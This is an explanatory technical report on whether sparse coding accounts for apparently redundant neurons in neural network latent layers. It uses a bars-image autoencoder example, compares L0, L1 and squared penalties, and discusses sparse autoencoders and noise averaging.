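# Sparse coding as an explanation for redundant neurons in neural network latent layers

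## What does it mean for several neurons to carry the same feature, and what is sparse coding?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, called neurons, that each compute one number. Researchers who inspect a layer of a trained network often find several neurons that seem to respond to the same thing, such as a particular stroke in a handwritten digit or an edge in a photograph. These neurons seem redundant, since one should be enough. One proposed explanation is sparse coding, an idea from neuroscience and signal processing. Under sparse coding, the layer represents each input with a few active neurons from a large set. Whether this explains the redundancy depends on what the neurons are doing, because "redundant" can describe several different arrangements.

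### Autoencoders, neurons and features

The simplest place to study the matter is the autoencoder, a network whose training target is its own input. An encoder maps the input $x$, for instance the pixel values of an image, to a list of numbers $h$, the activations of the latent layer. A decoder then maps $h$ back to an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the input. With a single latent layer the whole network is

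$$h = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are matrices of weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are vectors of constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to lower the reconstruction loss, usually the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ averaged over the training images. Without a constraint, the network could simply copy its input, so the designer either makes the latent layer narrower than the input or adds another constraint, such as a limit on the latent neurons' activity.

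A neuron is one coordinate of $h$. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a certain stroke. Features are harder to count than neurons, and the reconstruction loss doesn't require each feature to correspond to one neuron, because the loss depends only on $\hat{x}$. In a layer without $\sigma$, one could multiply $h$ by any invertible matrix and $W_d$ by its inverse, which would change every neuron's response but not the output. The nonlinearity removes much of this freedom, but a network can still represent one feature with several neurons, or several features with one neuron.

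### Three neurons for one bar

The rest of this report uses a small invented example, in which the images are 8 by 8 pixels and made of bars. There are eight possible horizontal bars, each filling a row, and eight vertical ones, each filling a column. Each bar appears independently with probability 1/8, so an image contains two bars on average. A pixel where two bars cross is as bright as any other lit pixel.

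The design follows the bars problem, which Peter Földiák introduced in 1990 to test whether a network can learn, without labels, the parts that make up images. The problem is now a standard exercise. *Learning in cognitive systems with autonomous dynamics* (2008) uses a square grid of any size, with a probability of 0.1 for each bar. *Bar Learning problem*, a tutorial for the neural simulator ANNarchy, uses the same grid and probability as here.

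Suppose an autoencoder with 32 latent neurons has learned to reconstruct these images, and three of its neurons, A, B and C, all fire on images that contain the top bar. They could be copies of one another, divide the feature among themselves, or be part of a joint code. The table gives the activations of A, B and C, in that order, under each arrangement.

| Image | Copies | Divided feature | Joint code |
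|---|---|---|---|
| Top bar alone | 1, 2, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Top bar and column 2 | 1, 2, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Top bar and column 7 | 1, 2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Row 2 alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Row 2, row 7 and column 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Copies respond identically to every input, up to a scale factor. The decoder multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's column of weights and adds up the results, so together the three neurons contribute a multiple of the fixed sum $w_A + 2w_B + 0.5w_C$, where $w_A$ is the column for neuron A, and so on. A single neuron with that sum as its column would have the same effect, so two of the three are strictly redundant.

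When a feature is divided, the neurons handle different cases of the top bar. In the table, A fires when no vertical bar crosses the top bar, B when at least one vertical bar stands in the left half of the image, and C when vertical bars stand only in the right half, so no two fire together. At the probabilities above, A covers about 34 per cent of the images that contain the top bar, B about 41 per cent and C about 24 per cent. Without B, the network would lose its signal for the top bar in about two in five of these images, so B is not surplus, even if its preferred images closely resemble those of A and C.

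In a joint code, each bar has its own pattern of three active neurons, and a neuron can belong to more than one pattern. A also belongs to the pattern for row 2, B to that for column 5 and C to that for row 7, so only all three together identify the top bar. Sharing neurons in this way lets a code represent more items. Földiák and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that $N$ on/off neurons can represent at most $N$ items if each item has its own neuron, but $2^N$ if the code uses every combination. Thirty-two neurons can form 4,960 different triples. The drawback is interference. In the last line of the table, row 2, row 7 and column 5 together switch on A, B and C although the top bar is absent. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls these false appearances "ghost" items, and they become more common as more units are active at once.

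People loosely call all three arrangements redundant because in each, several neurons activate for one recognisable thing. Only copies are redundant in the strict sense that you could remove a neuron without losing anything.

Joint codes are closely related to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, or patterns of activation across the layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes superposition as common in neural networks. Since each feature then involves several neurons, superposition can look like redundancy to anyone who examines neurons one at a time. The bars network has 32 neurons for 16 bars, so it does not need superposition if the bars are its only features. But it might also represent crossings or whole combinations of bars, which would raise the number of features far above 16.

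### From Barlow to Olshausen and Field

Sparse coding began as a theory of sensory processing. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory pathways recode their messages to reduce redundancy, an idea now called the efficient coding hypothesis. Redundancy here means that one part of a message is statistically predictable from another. For example, a pixel next to a bright pixel is usually bright too. This differs from redundancy in the sense of having spare neurons, though the two meanings are easy to confuse.

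A decade later, Barlow argued in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the smallest number of *active* neurons. This version of the idea limits how many neurons are active, but not how many there are in total. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow wrote that his first version had put too much weight on compression and on using few neurons. The anatomy supports this change, since the primary visual cortex has, by Földiák's figures, about a hundred times as many neurons as there are optic nerve fibres supplying it.

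Földiák's 1990 network applied the principle through three local rules, which he summarises in the same 2002 article. Connections from the input strengthen when both ends are active together (Hebbian learning), so neurons learn to detect recurring patterns. Each neuron's threshold adjusts to keep activity low. Connections between neurons in the layer become more inhibitory when the two fire together (anti-Hebbian learning), which keeps their responses from duplicating one another. Because copies always fire together, these inhibitory connections, which a plain autoencoder lacks, work directly against them.

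In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field replaced the local rules with an explicit quantity to minimise. Their algorithm, described in Olshausen's *Learning linear, sparse, factorial codes*, represents an image as a weighted sum of basis functions and learns basis functions whose weights are usually zero. When applied to natural images, it produced small, localised patterns that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which are the patterns of light those cells respond to. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then examined the case where there are more basis functions than input dimensions.

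### The objective

Later work mostly calls the basis functions atoms and the whole set of them a dictionary. A common modern form of the learning problem is

$$\min_{D,\,a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(K)}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \|x^{(k)} - D a^{(k)}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a^{(k)}\|_1 \right) \quad \text{subject to } \|d_j\|_2 = 1 \text{ for every } j$$

The $k$-th of the $K$ inputs is $x^{(k)}$, a vector of $N$ numbers. The dictionary $D$ is an $N \times M$ matrix, and its $j$-th column $d_j$ is one atom. The vector $a^{(k)}$ holds the $M$ coefficients, which are the amounts of each atom that go into input $k$. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which $\|a^{(k)}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. *Sparse and silent coding in neural circuits*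 (Lőrincz, Palotai and Szirtes, 2010) gives the same expression for a single input and a known dictionary.

The condition on the length of the atoms prevents rescaling from lowering the penalty. Without it, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would leave the reconstruction $Da$ unchanged but halve the penalty. Repeating this would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the coefficients any sparser.

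In the bars example, the atom for the top bar has eight pixels at $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35, and zeros elsewhere. A coefficient of $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.83, restores the bar to full brightness. An image with the top bar and column 2 needs two such coefficients and zeros for the rest, so the penalty is $5.66\lambda$. The reconstruction is slightly off because the atoms add where the bars cross, giving that pixel a value of 2 instead of 1.

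One could also count the nonzero coefficients instead of summing their sizes. This L0 penalty matches "few active units" more closely, but minimising it is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The L1 sum is far easier to minimise, and Lőrincz and colleagues report that it leads to the same solution under certain conditions. The two penalties do treat copies differently.

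In an autoencoder, a neuron's activation corresponds to a coefficient in sparse coding, and its column of decoder weights to an atom. A plain autoencoder's loss contains only the reconstruction term, with no penalty on activity, so if its activations turn out to be sparse, something else has made them so.

### Four uses of one term

"Sparse coding" can refer to either of two properties of activity or either of two methods. Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011), in *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, trace several assumptions in neuroscience to theorists and experimenters having defined "sparse" differently. One such assumption is that if each neuron responds rarely, only a few neurons must be active at a time.

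Population and lifetime sparseness can both be seen in a grid with a row for each image, a column for each neuron, and a mark wherever the neuron is active. Population sparseness means few marks in each row, so each image activates few neurons. Lifetime sparseness means few marks in each column, so each neuron is active on few images. For on/off neurons, the average fraction of marked cells per row equals the average per column, because both are calculated from the same marks. But a layer can have few marks in every column and still have many in some rows. If all 32 neurons of the bars network fired only for the top bar, each would be active on one image in eight, yet every image with a top bar would activate all 32.

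Földiák and Endres use perfectly correlated units in this way to show that selective neurons do not guarantee a sparse code. They therefore also require accurate reconstruction, which rules out the extreme case because 32 copies of a top-bar detector cannot reconstruct the other fifteen bars. This requirement is much less effective against three copies, because the network would still have 29 neurons for those fifteen bars.

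"Sparse coding" also refers to the optimisation problem described above and the algorithms that solve it. A layer can have sparse activity without solving that problem or a similar one.

Many people now associate sparse coding with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a research tool. An SAE is an autoencoder trained with a sparsity constraint, today mostly on the activations of another network, and its neurons are usually called latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as classical sparse coding applied to a network's internal activations instead of images or sounds. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the input is a vector of 768 activations from an image patch, the SAE has 8,192 latents, and the loss is the mean squared reconstruction error plus 0.01 times the mean absolute activation of the latents. Researchers hope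 that each latent will correspond to one feature, even where superposition has mixed the features across the original neurons.

SAEs differ from conventional sparse coding in how they find the coefficients. Conventional methods search for the best coefficients for each input, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers unworkable at the scale of modern language models. An SAE's encoder computes them in one pass. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder, which is nearly linear, is too simple to find the solutions that a proper search would find, even when the dictionary is known in advance. The experimenter also chooses the SAE's width, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes from the unknown number of features in the model. Two latents that look alike may therefore be a product of the SAE and its settings. The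 activations that go into an SAE can also be dense, so a sparse description of a layer does not mean that the layer itself is sparse.

### A redundant dictionary and redundant activity

Dictionaries have a redundancy of their own. Olshausen and Field call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the effective dimensionality of the input. The atoms of such a dictionary are not independent of one another, so the same input can be written in more than one way. The bars already show this on a small scale. An image with every pixel on is the sum of all eight rows, and equally the sum of all eight columns, or half of each. Because of that one overlap, sums of the 16 bars fill only 15 dimensions. Measured against those 15, a layer of 32 neurons is overcomplete about twice over; measured against the 64 pixels, it is not overcomplete at all. (Real bars images stray a little outside the 15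 dimensions, since brightness does not add up where bars cross.)

A dictionary can be redundant without several neurons being active for the same thing at the same time. If we add a seventeenth atom in which all 64 pixels are lit, the fully lit image gains another description, with by far the smallest coefficient sum. It needs a single coefficient of 8, while the eight rows need coefficients that sum to 22.6. The new atom makes the dictionary more redundant but reduces the number of active units from eight to one. Olshausen and Field make the general point that sparsifying an overcomplete code recruits only the basis functions needed for a given input.

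A layer can also have redundant neurons without being overcomplete. A layer of ten neurons is much too small to be overcomplete for these images, but it could still contain three whose activations rise and fall together on every input.

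## How much redundancy does sparse coding predict?

Sparse coding penalizes the activity of neurons but not their number. A silent neuron adds nothing to the loss, so a layer can have many more neurons than it needs. The spare neurons might copy existing ones, take over special cases of a feature, or stay silent on every input. Which of these happens depends partly on how the penalty measures activity. The simplest case in which different measures give different results has only two atoms.

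### Two identical atoms

Suppose a dictionary contains the same unit-length atom $d$ twice, and the input is $d$ itself, so that it has strength 1. The two coefficients, $a_1$ and $a_2$, cannot be negative. Together the atoms reconstruct the input as $(a_1 + a_2)d$, so the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a_1 - a_2)^2 + \text{penalty}(a_1, a_2)$$

The factor of one half is a common convention that simplifies the arithmetic. The objective in the previous section omits it, so a penalty weight of 0.1 here corresponds to 0.2 there.

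An L0 penalty with weight 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss for each active atom. One atom with a coefficient of 1 reconstructs the input perfectly, for a total loss of 0.1. Using both raises the penalty to 0.2, however the coefficients are split between them. The best code therefore uses only one atom, and it can be either one.

Under an L1 penalty with weight 0.1, the loss depends only on the sum $s = a_1 + a_2$. It equals $\frac{1}{2}(1-s)^2 + 0.1s$, which is lowest at $s = 0.9$. Raising the sum above 0.9 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. At the minimum, the error term is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.09, for a total loss of 0.095. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0, 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.45 and 0.45 all give this loss.

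A squared penalty, $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times (a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, favours using both atoms. The best code with one atom has a coefficient of 0.909 and a loss of 0.045. With both atoms at 0.476, the loss falls to 0.024. A third copy would lower it to 0.016, and every further copy would lower it a little more.

| Penalty | One atom active | Both equally active | Cheapest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Any split |
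| L0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | One atom |
| L1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | Any split |
| Squared | 0.045 | 0.024 | Even split |

The penalties differ in how much they grow when a neuron becomes slightly more active. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* describes the L1 penalty as pushing equally hard on every nonzero coefficient, and the squared penalty as pushing in proportion to the coefficient's size. Under a squared penalty, a little activity in a silent neuron adds almost nothing to the total, so moving some activity there from a busy neuron always lowers the penalty. Under L1, the same move leaves the penalty unchanged. Under L0, a neuron incurs the full penalty as soon as it becomes active.

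Statisticians know this problem as regression, with the input as the response and the atoms as the predictors. With an L1 penalty, it is called the lasso. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) prove that any strictly convex penalty, such as the squared penalty, gives two identical predictors the same coefficient. For the lasso, they prove that splitting the sum of the two coefficients between the predictors in any proportion still gives a best solution.

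L1 therefore allows copies but doesn't favour them. A plain autoencoder also allows them, since without a penalty every split that reconstructs the input is equally good. Of these penalties, only the squared one favours copies, and it isn't a sparsity penalty, because it spreads activity over as many neurons as possible. Weight decay (a squared penalty on the weights) and noise in the activations can also favour spreading a feature over several neurons, but neither is part of sparse coding.

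The KL penalty controls lifetime sparseness by penalizing each neuron whose mean activity over the whole training set differs from a target. If the target is 1/8 and the top bar appears in 1/8 of the images, three on/off neurons that each fire for exactly those images all meet the target and incur no penalty. A neuron that never fires incurs a large one. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage copies, and it pushes spare neurons to become active.

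### Does an L1 penalty remove copies?

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, argues that the L1 penalty in ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suppresses redundant features. The paper develops a network without a decoder, and makes this argument while explaining why ordinary SAEs work. Oursland reasons that if two features encode identical information, the decoder can use either one and gains nothing from using both, so the redundant copy's activity adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

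The argument holds if the copy's activity adds to the other neuron's activity rather than replacing part of it. Suppose one neuron fires at 0.9 and its copy's decoder weights are all zero. The copy's activity then raises the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training will reduce it to zero. The argument also holds if the atoms differ in length. An atom of length 0.8 needs a coefficient of 1.25 to do what a unit-length atom does with a coefficient of 1, so the L1 penalty is lower for the longer atom. Under L0 the argument holds without these conditions, because the penalty counts every active neuron.

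It fails when the decoder uses two equal atoms together. One neuron can then be more active and the other less, without changing the penalty on their sum. Ordinary gradient descent also won't separate two neurons with identical encoder and decoder weights, because they receive identical gradients.

Oursland's experiments do not test the claim about L1. They use 64-unit versions of the decoder-free model, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The redundancy score is the sum of the squared correlations between different units, counting each pair twice, so 64 perfectly correlated units would score 4,032. The score was 1,875 with a term that keeps units from going dead but none that discourages correlation. Adding a decorrelation penalty lowered it to 29.

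Oursland describes the units in the first of these runs as nearly identical. If all pairs are equally correlated, a score of 1,875 means a correlation of about 0.68, which is high but well short of identity. Two blocks of 32 exact copies, uncorrelated with each other, would score 1,984, so the units may instead have formed blocks. Either way, units can become strongly correlated when nothing in the loss discourages it. But this model had no L1 penalty, and Oursland compared it with a standard SAE on classification accuracy, sparsity, size and reconstruction error, not on redundancy. The standard SAE had an L1 weight of 0.01 and an average of 32 of its 64 latents active per image, so even measuring its redundancy would have described a rather dense code.

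Exact ties are also rarer than the two-atom example suggests. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) shows that the solution is almost surely unique when the predictors' entries come from a continuous distribution. When predictors take discrete values or are perfectly collinear, several best solutions may exist, all with the same coefficient sum. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) adds that no two of them can give the same variable opposite signs. The bars images contain a tie even without any copies, because the fully lit image can be built from either its eight rows or its eight columns.

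When solutions tie, the number of active neurons can depend on the algorithm, even with the same dictionary and penalty. Breheny, in lecture notes for a University of Iowa course, points out that coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time, gives different lasso estimates depending on the order of the variables. In the two-atom example, it sets the first coefficient to 0.9 and leaves the second at zero. A method that starts both coefficients at zero and adjusts them together ends with each at 0.45.

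Learned weights are real numbers, so a network is more likely to contain near-copies than exact copies. Zou and Hastie observe that the lasso tends to select only one variable from a highly correlated group, and show that the difference between two variables' coefficients does not have to shrink to zero as their correlation approaches 1. Even if two atoms are only 2 degrees apart, turning the input from one to the other moves all the activity from the first atom's neuron to the second's. So under the best L1 code, neurons with nearly identical atoms can respond quite differently to the same images.

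### Why a varied feature gets divided

Features usually vary, as when a handwritten stroke leans left or right, and each version is a slightly different vector. Suppose two unit-length atoms are 40 degrees apart and the input is a unit vector midway between them. Each atom is 20 degrees from the input, so reconstructing the input exactly requires a coefficient of $1/(2\cos 20°)$, or 0.532, on each atom. The total activity is 1.064, compared with 1 for a single atom pointing in the same direction as the input.

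The reason is the triangle inequality, by which a path made of several steps is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. Coefficients of unit-length atoms therefore add up to at least the length of the vector they build:

$$\|x\|_2 = \Big\|\sum_j a_j d_j\Big\|_2 \le \sum_j a_j$$

The two sides are equal only if every active atom points in the direction of $x$. This is true of one dedicated atom and of any number of copies of it, so using copies gives the same L1 penalty as using one atom. Using atoms with different directions always gives a larger penalty.

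If we allow some reconstruction error and use an L1 weight of 0.1, the total loss for the input is 0.101 with the two outer atoms and 0.095 with its own atom. The difference is larger with an L0 penalty of 0.1 per active atom. Without the middle atom, the lowest loss is 0.158, reached by using one outer atom and accepting the error. With the middle atom, the loss falls to 0.1.

An L1 layer benefits more from giving a spare neuron a new direction than from making it a copy of another neuron. Let the residual $r$ be the part of an input that its best L1 code fails to reconstruct. Then $d_j \cdot r$ equals the penalty weight $\lambda$ for every active atom $d_j$. Adding a unit-length atom that points along $r$ lowers the loss if $r$ is longer than $\lambda$. This condition always holds when two atoms with different directions are active, because $r$ cannot be parallel to both.

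A copy can become this new atom without increasing the L1 sum, since the other copy can take over its activation. At the global optimum, exact copies can therefore survive only if no input would benefit from another atom, which in practice means that every input stronger than $\lambda$ already has an atom of its own. No layer of ordinary size has nearly enough atoms for this on real images. But this result applies to the best possible dictionary, which training may never find, particularly since the gain can be small and identical neurons stay identical.

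In the bars network, sixteen neurons can represent the sixteen bars, which leaves sixteen spare. A spare neuron's atom could combine the top bar with column 2, forming a cross of 15 pixels. This atom reconstructs the image of those two bars exactly with a coefficient of $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.87. The two separate bar atoms need coefficients totaling 5.66 and get the crossing pixel wrong. The two bars appear together in one image in 64, so the combined atom would often be useful.

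Once the network has this atom, the top-bar neuron no longer needs to fire when column 2 is present. A search for neurons that respond to the top bar would find both neurons, but they handle different images. This is the divided feature of the previous section, and it occurs because the L1 penalty is lower when larger units account for more of an image at once. A related effect in SAEs is called feature splitting. There are 120 possible pairs of bars and at most sixteen spare neurons, so the pairs the network learns would probably differ between training runs.

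Dividing a feature among more neurons brings quickly diminishing benefits. An input midway between two neighbouring atoms needs more total activity than an input aligned with one atom. The excess is 6.4 per cent when the atoms are 40 degrees apart, 1.5 per cent at 20 degrees and 0.4 per cent at 10 degrees, so halving the angle cuts it to about a quarter. Sparse coding should therefore give many neurons to features that are common, strong and variable, and few to the rest. Atoms 10 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so anyone comparing decoder weights could mistake them for copies.

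How cleanly the neurons divide the feature depends on the penalty. With the L0 penalty of 0.1, one atom of the 40-degree pair represents every input up to the midpoint, and the other represents the rest. With an L1 penalty of weight 0.1, the second atom becomes active once the input is about 2 degrees away from the first. Both atoms are then active over most of the range, with one coefficient falling as the other rises.

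Spare neurons may also go unused. In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) point out that a code can be sparse because most of its units are dead, meaning they never activate for any input. They distinguish this from a sparse distributed code, in which every unit is used but very few are active for any one input. A dead neuron is a missed opportunity according to the argument above, but a ReLU neuron that is off for every training image receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so training may never reactivate it.

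### Competition between overlapping atoms

When a feature is divided among similar atoms, an input that matches one atom also resembles its neighbours. If each neuron only measured this resemblance, similar neurons would fire together. Sparse coding avoids this through explaining away, in which an atom that already accounts for part of the input makes other atoms unnecessary for that part.

Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen (2008) built this competition into a neural circuit in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits*. Tutorial slides by Olshausen summarise such a circuit as leaky integrators with excitation from the input, local inhibition and a threshold. In this locally competitive algorithm, each neuron has an internal state $u_i$ that changes according to

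$$\tau \frac{du_i}{dt} = d_i \cdot x - u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, a_j, \qquad a_i = \max(0,\, u_i - \lambda)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how fast $u_i$ changes. The product $d_i \cdot x$ measures how well the input matches the neuron's atom. Every other active neuron inhibits this one in proportion to its activity and to the overlap between their atoms. The neuron's output is the amount by which $u_i$ exceeds the threshold $\lambda$, or zero if $u_i$ is below it. With this threshold, the circuit settles on a solution of the L1 problem.

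In the earlier example of two atoms 40 degrees apart, an input of strength 1 that matches the first atom exactly gives the first neuron a drive of 1 and the second a drive of 0.77, the overlap between the atoms. With a threshold of 0.1, the second neuron would fire at 0.67 without inhibition. But the first neuron settles at 0.9 and inhibits the second by 0.69, which leaves the second neuron's state at about 0.08. That is below the threshold, so the second neuron is silent even though the input strongly resembles its atom.

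Competition between two neurons that are exact copies does not determine how they divide the activity. Each inhibits the other at full strength, and the circuit is in balance whenever their activities add up to 0.9. Any difference between them persists while both are active, so neurons that start from rest end at 0.45 each. In Földiák's network, by contrast, the inhibitory connection between two neurons strengthens whenever they fire together.

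An ordinary autoencoder has no such circuit, since its encoder computes every activation in one pass. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the form of the encoder restricts which codes an SAE can produce. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary, but some kinds of explaining away require a more complex region.

An autoencoder can show more simultaneous activity among similar neurons than its sparsity penalty alone would predict. For example, if a dictionary has three atoms at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, the best L1 code for an input that matches an outer atom activates only that atom, whatever the input's strength. When all inputs have strength 1, a ReLU encoder can keep the middle neuron silent for the outer inputs by setting its threshold so that it fires only within 10 degrees of its own atom. With that threshold, however, an input twice as strong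 activates the neuron from as far as 60 degrees away. No choice of weights makes the neuron fire for its own atom and stay silent for the outer ones at both strengths.

Some SAEs bring back a form of competition. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero, so each active copy of a neuron takes up one of the $k$ places. With $k = 3$, three active copies of a top-bar neuron would leave no room for any other bar in the image.

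### Several neurons per feature

A joint code with three active neurons out of 32 has the 4,960 possible patterns counted in the previous section. Each neuron is active in 465 of them, the number of ways to choose the other two active neurons from the remaining 31. Two patterns drawn at random share 0.28 active neurons on average. About 74 per cent of pairs share none, 25 per cent share one, and fewer than 2 per cent share two.

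Even neurons that share a pattern are mostly active at different times. Of the 465 patterns that include neuron A, only 30 also include neuron B. If all patterns were equally common and occurred one at a time, B would be active about 6 per cent of the time that A was. Yet someone who examined only one feature whose pattern includes both neurons would see both fire every time it appeared.

Representing the sixteen bars takes far fewer patterns. With three neurons per bar, the patterns have 48 places to fill, so each of the 32 neurons belongs to 1.5 patterns on average. Neurons that share a pattern would then be active together much more often, and a joint code in a small network could look much like a set of copies. The network still couldn't give every bar its own three neurons, since 32 neurons form only ten non-overlapping groups of three.

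The L1 objective doesn't favour a joint code when there are enough atoms for each feature to have its own. If a bar is an equal mixture of three perpendicular atoms, building it at strength 1 takes a total activity of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, whereas a dedicated atom would need 1. Sparse coding predicts joint codes when a layer must represent more features than it has neurons, but not when 32 neurons represent only sixteen bars.

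Interference limits how many neurons each pattern should use. When two three-neuron patterns with no neuron in common are active together, their six neurons form 20 different trios, 18 of which belong to absent items. With three such patterns, 81 of the 84 trios belong to absent items. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) cites a classic result for a type of memory network that stores pairs of on/off patterns. The network's capacity is highest when the number of active units grows roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the total, which gives about five for 32 units.

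A network can keep a small, fixed number of units active and still use its patterns poorly. Ramos and colleagues note that standard measures of sparseness would give the same score to a code that spreads its active units at random and one that uses the same few for every input. They propose measuring how evenly activity is spread over the units, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. If the same three of 32 neurons fired for every image, the score would be 0.32. But a high score doesn't rule out duplicate neurons. Ten separate groups of three, used equally often, would score 0.98, even though the neurons in each group always fire together and could be replaced by one.

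### What the hypothesis predicts and what it forbids

The sparse coding hypothesis makes several predictions about neurons that seem to carry the same feature, provided that training comes reasonably close to the best code:

- Most of them handle different cases of the feature. As the layer gets wider, the cases become narrower and neighbouring atoms more alike.
- Among images that contain the feature, neighbouring neurons tend to trade off, with one less active where the other is more so.
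- Where neurons do fire together for a feature, each also takes part in representing other features, and this becomes more common as the number of features grows relative to the number of neurons.
- A heavier L0 penalty reduces the number of copies. A heavier L1 penalty need not, because it raises the cost of every split equally.

The hypothesis mainly rules out a group of neurons that always fire together, fire for only one feature, and are each as active as a single neuron would have to be if it represented that feature without the others.

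Suppose three neurons do this for an input of strength 1. To avoid overshooting, each must have an atom only a third of a unit long. With an L1 weight of 0.1, their loss is lowest when each fires at 0.7, where it is 0.255. One neuron with a unit-length atom has a minimum loss of 0.095. An L0 penalty with the same weight is 0.3 for the group and 0.1 for the single neuron.

The probabilistic form of sparse coding is also hard to reconcile with such a group. Olshausen's slides describe its prior, the assumed distribution of coefficients before any image is observed, as both sparse and factorial, which means that the coefficients are independent of each other. If three neurons each fired independently for one image in eight, all three would fire together for one image in 512. A private group of three fires together for one image in eight, 64 times as often. Coefficients inferred from real images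 needn't be fully independent, but neurons that always fire together are as far from independent as possible.

A weaker kind of private group is harder to exclude. Three copies with unit-length atoms, each firing at 0.3, have the same loss under L1, 0.095, as one neuron firing at 0.9. The L1 version of the hypothesis therefore permits them for any given dictionary, although in the best dictionary two of the three would serve another purpose. Finding such a group would not refute L1 sparse coding as a description of the layer. But it also would not be evidence that L1 sparse coding explains the copies, because an autoencoder with no penalty permits the same group.

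## Could the copies protect against noise, or be left over from training?

Unlike L1 sparse coding, two other explanations predict groups of neurons that always fire together for one feature. The first is that the copies are useful because the decoder can average them to cancel part of the noise in each one. The second is that training produces copies that have no use, and nothing in the loss removes them.

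### Averaging out noise

Suppose a neuron should fire at strength 1 for the top bar, but random noise with variance $s$ disturbs its activation. If $n$ copies carry the same signal and each has its own independent noise, the decoder can take their average. The signal stays at 1, and the variance of the noise falls to

$$\frac{1}{n^2}(s + s + \dots + s) = \frac{s}{n}$$

Without a penalty on activity, adding copies would always reduce the loss. If each active copy adds $c$ to the loss, the total is $s/n + cn$. Its slope is $-s/n^2 + c$, which is zero at $n = \sqrt{s/c}$. With $s = 0.04$ and $c = 0.0025$, the loss is lowest with four copies.

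| Copies | Remaining noise | Activity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 8 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 | 0.0250 |

Because of the square root, the noise would have to be four times as strong before eight copies became the best choice.

The argument depends on the noise being independent from one copy to the next. If the noise in any two copies has correlation $\rho$, the average has variance $s\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$. Averaging removes no noise at a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging four copies removes only 37.5 per cent of the noise variance, and no number of copies can remove more than half.

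The noise explanation also requires a limit on how strongly each neuron can fire. A single neuron that fires at 2 instead of 1, with a decoder column half as long, reduces the noise to $s/4$, the same as four copies. If $c$ is the penalty per unit of activity, as with L1, the total penalty is 0.005 for this neuron and 0.01 for the four copies. So if neurons can fire more strongly, increasing one neuron's activity adds less penalty than adding copies.

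### Neurons with limited capacity

Doi and Lewicki (2004), in *Sparse Coding of Natural Images Using an Overcomplete Set*, built a limit of this kind into a sparse coding model. They pointed out that earlier models had treated each unit as if it could carry unlimited information, which real neurons cannot. In their model, each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, Gaussian noise is added to the result, and a linear decoder reconstructs the image from the noisy values. The training objective combines the reconstruction error, a reward for sparseness, and a penalty that holds the variance of each unit's signal near a fixed target. Without the variance penalty, the units could make the noise negligible by amplifying their signals. The noise level is the noise variance as a percentage of the target signal variance.

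The first experiment used two units on artificial two-dimensional data, generated by mixing two independent sources. Without noise, the units recovered the two sources and reconstructed the data perfectly. At a noise level of 80 per cent, the two units became almost completely redundant. Both represented the direction in which the data varied most, and the reconstruction error was 32.2 per cent. With sixteen units at the same noise level, the error fell to 6.8 per cent.

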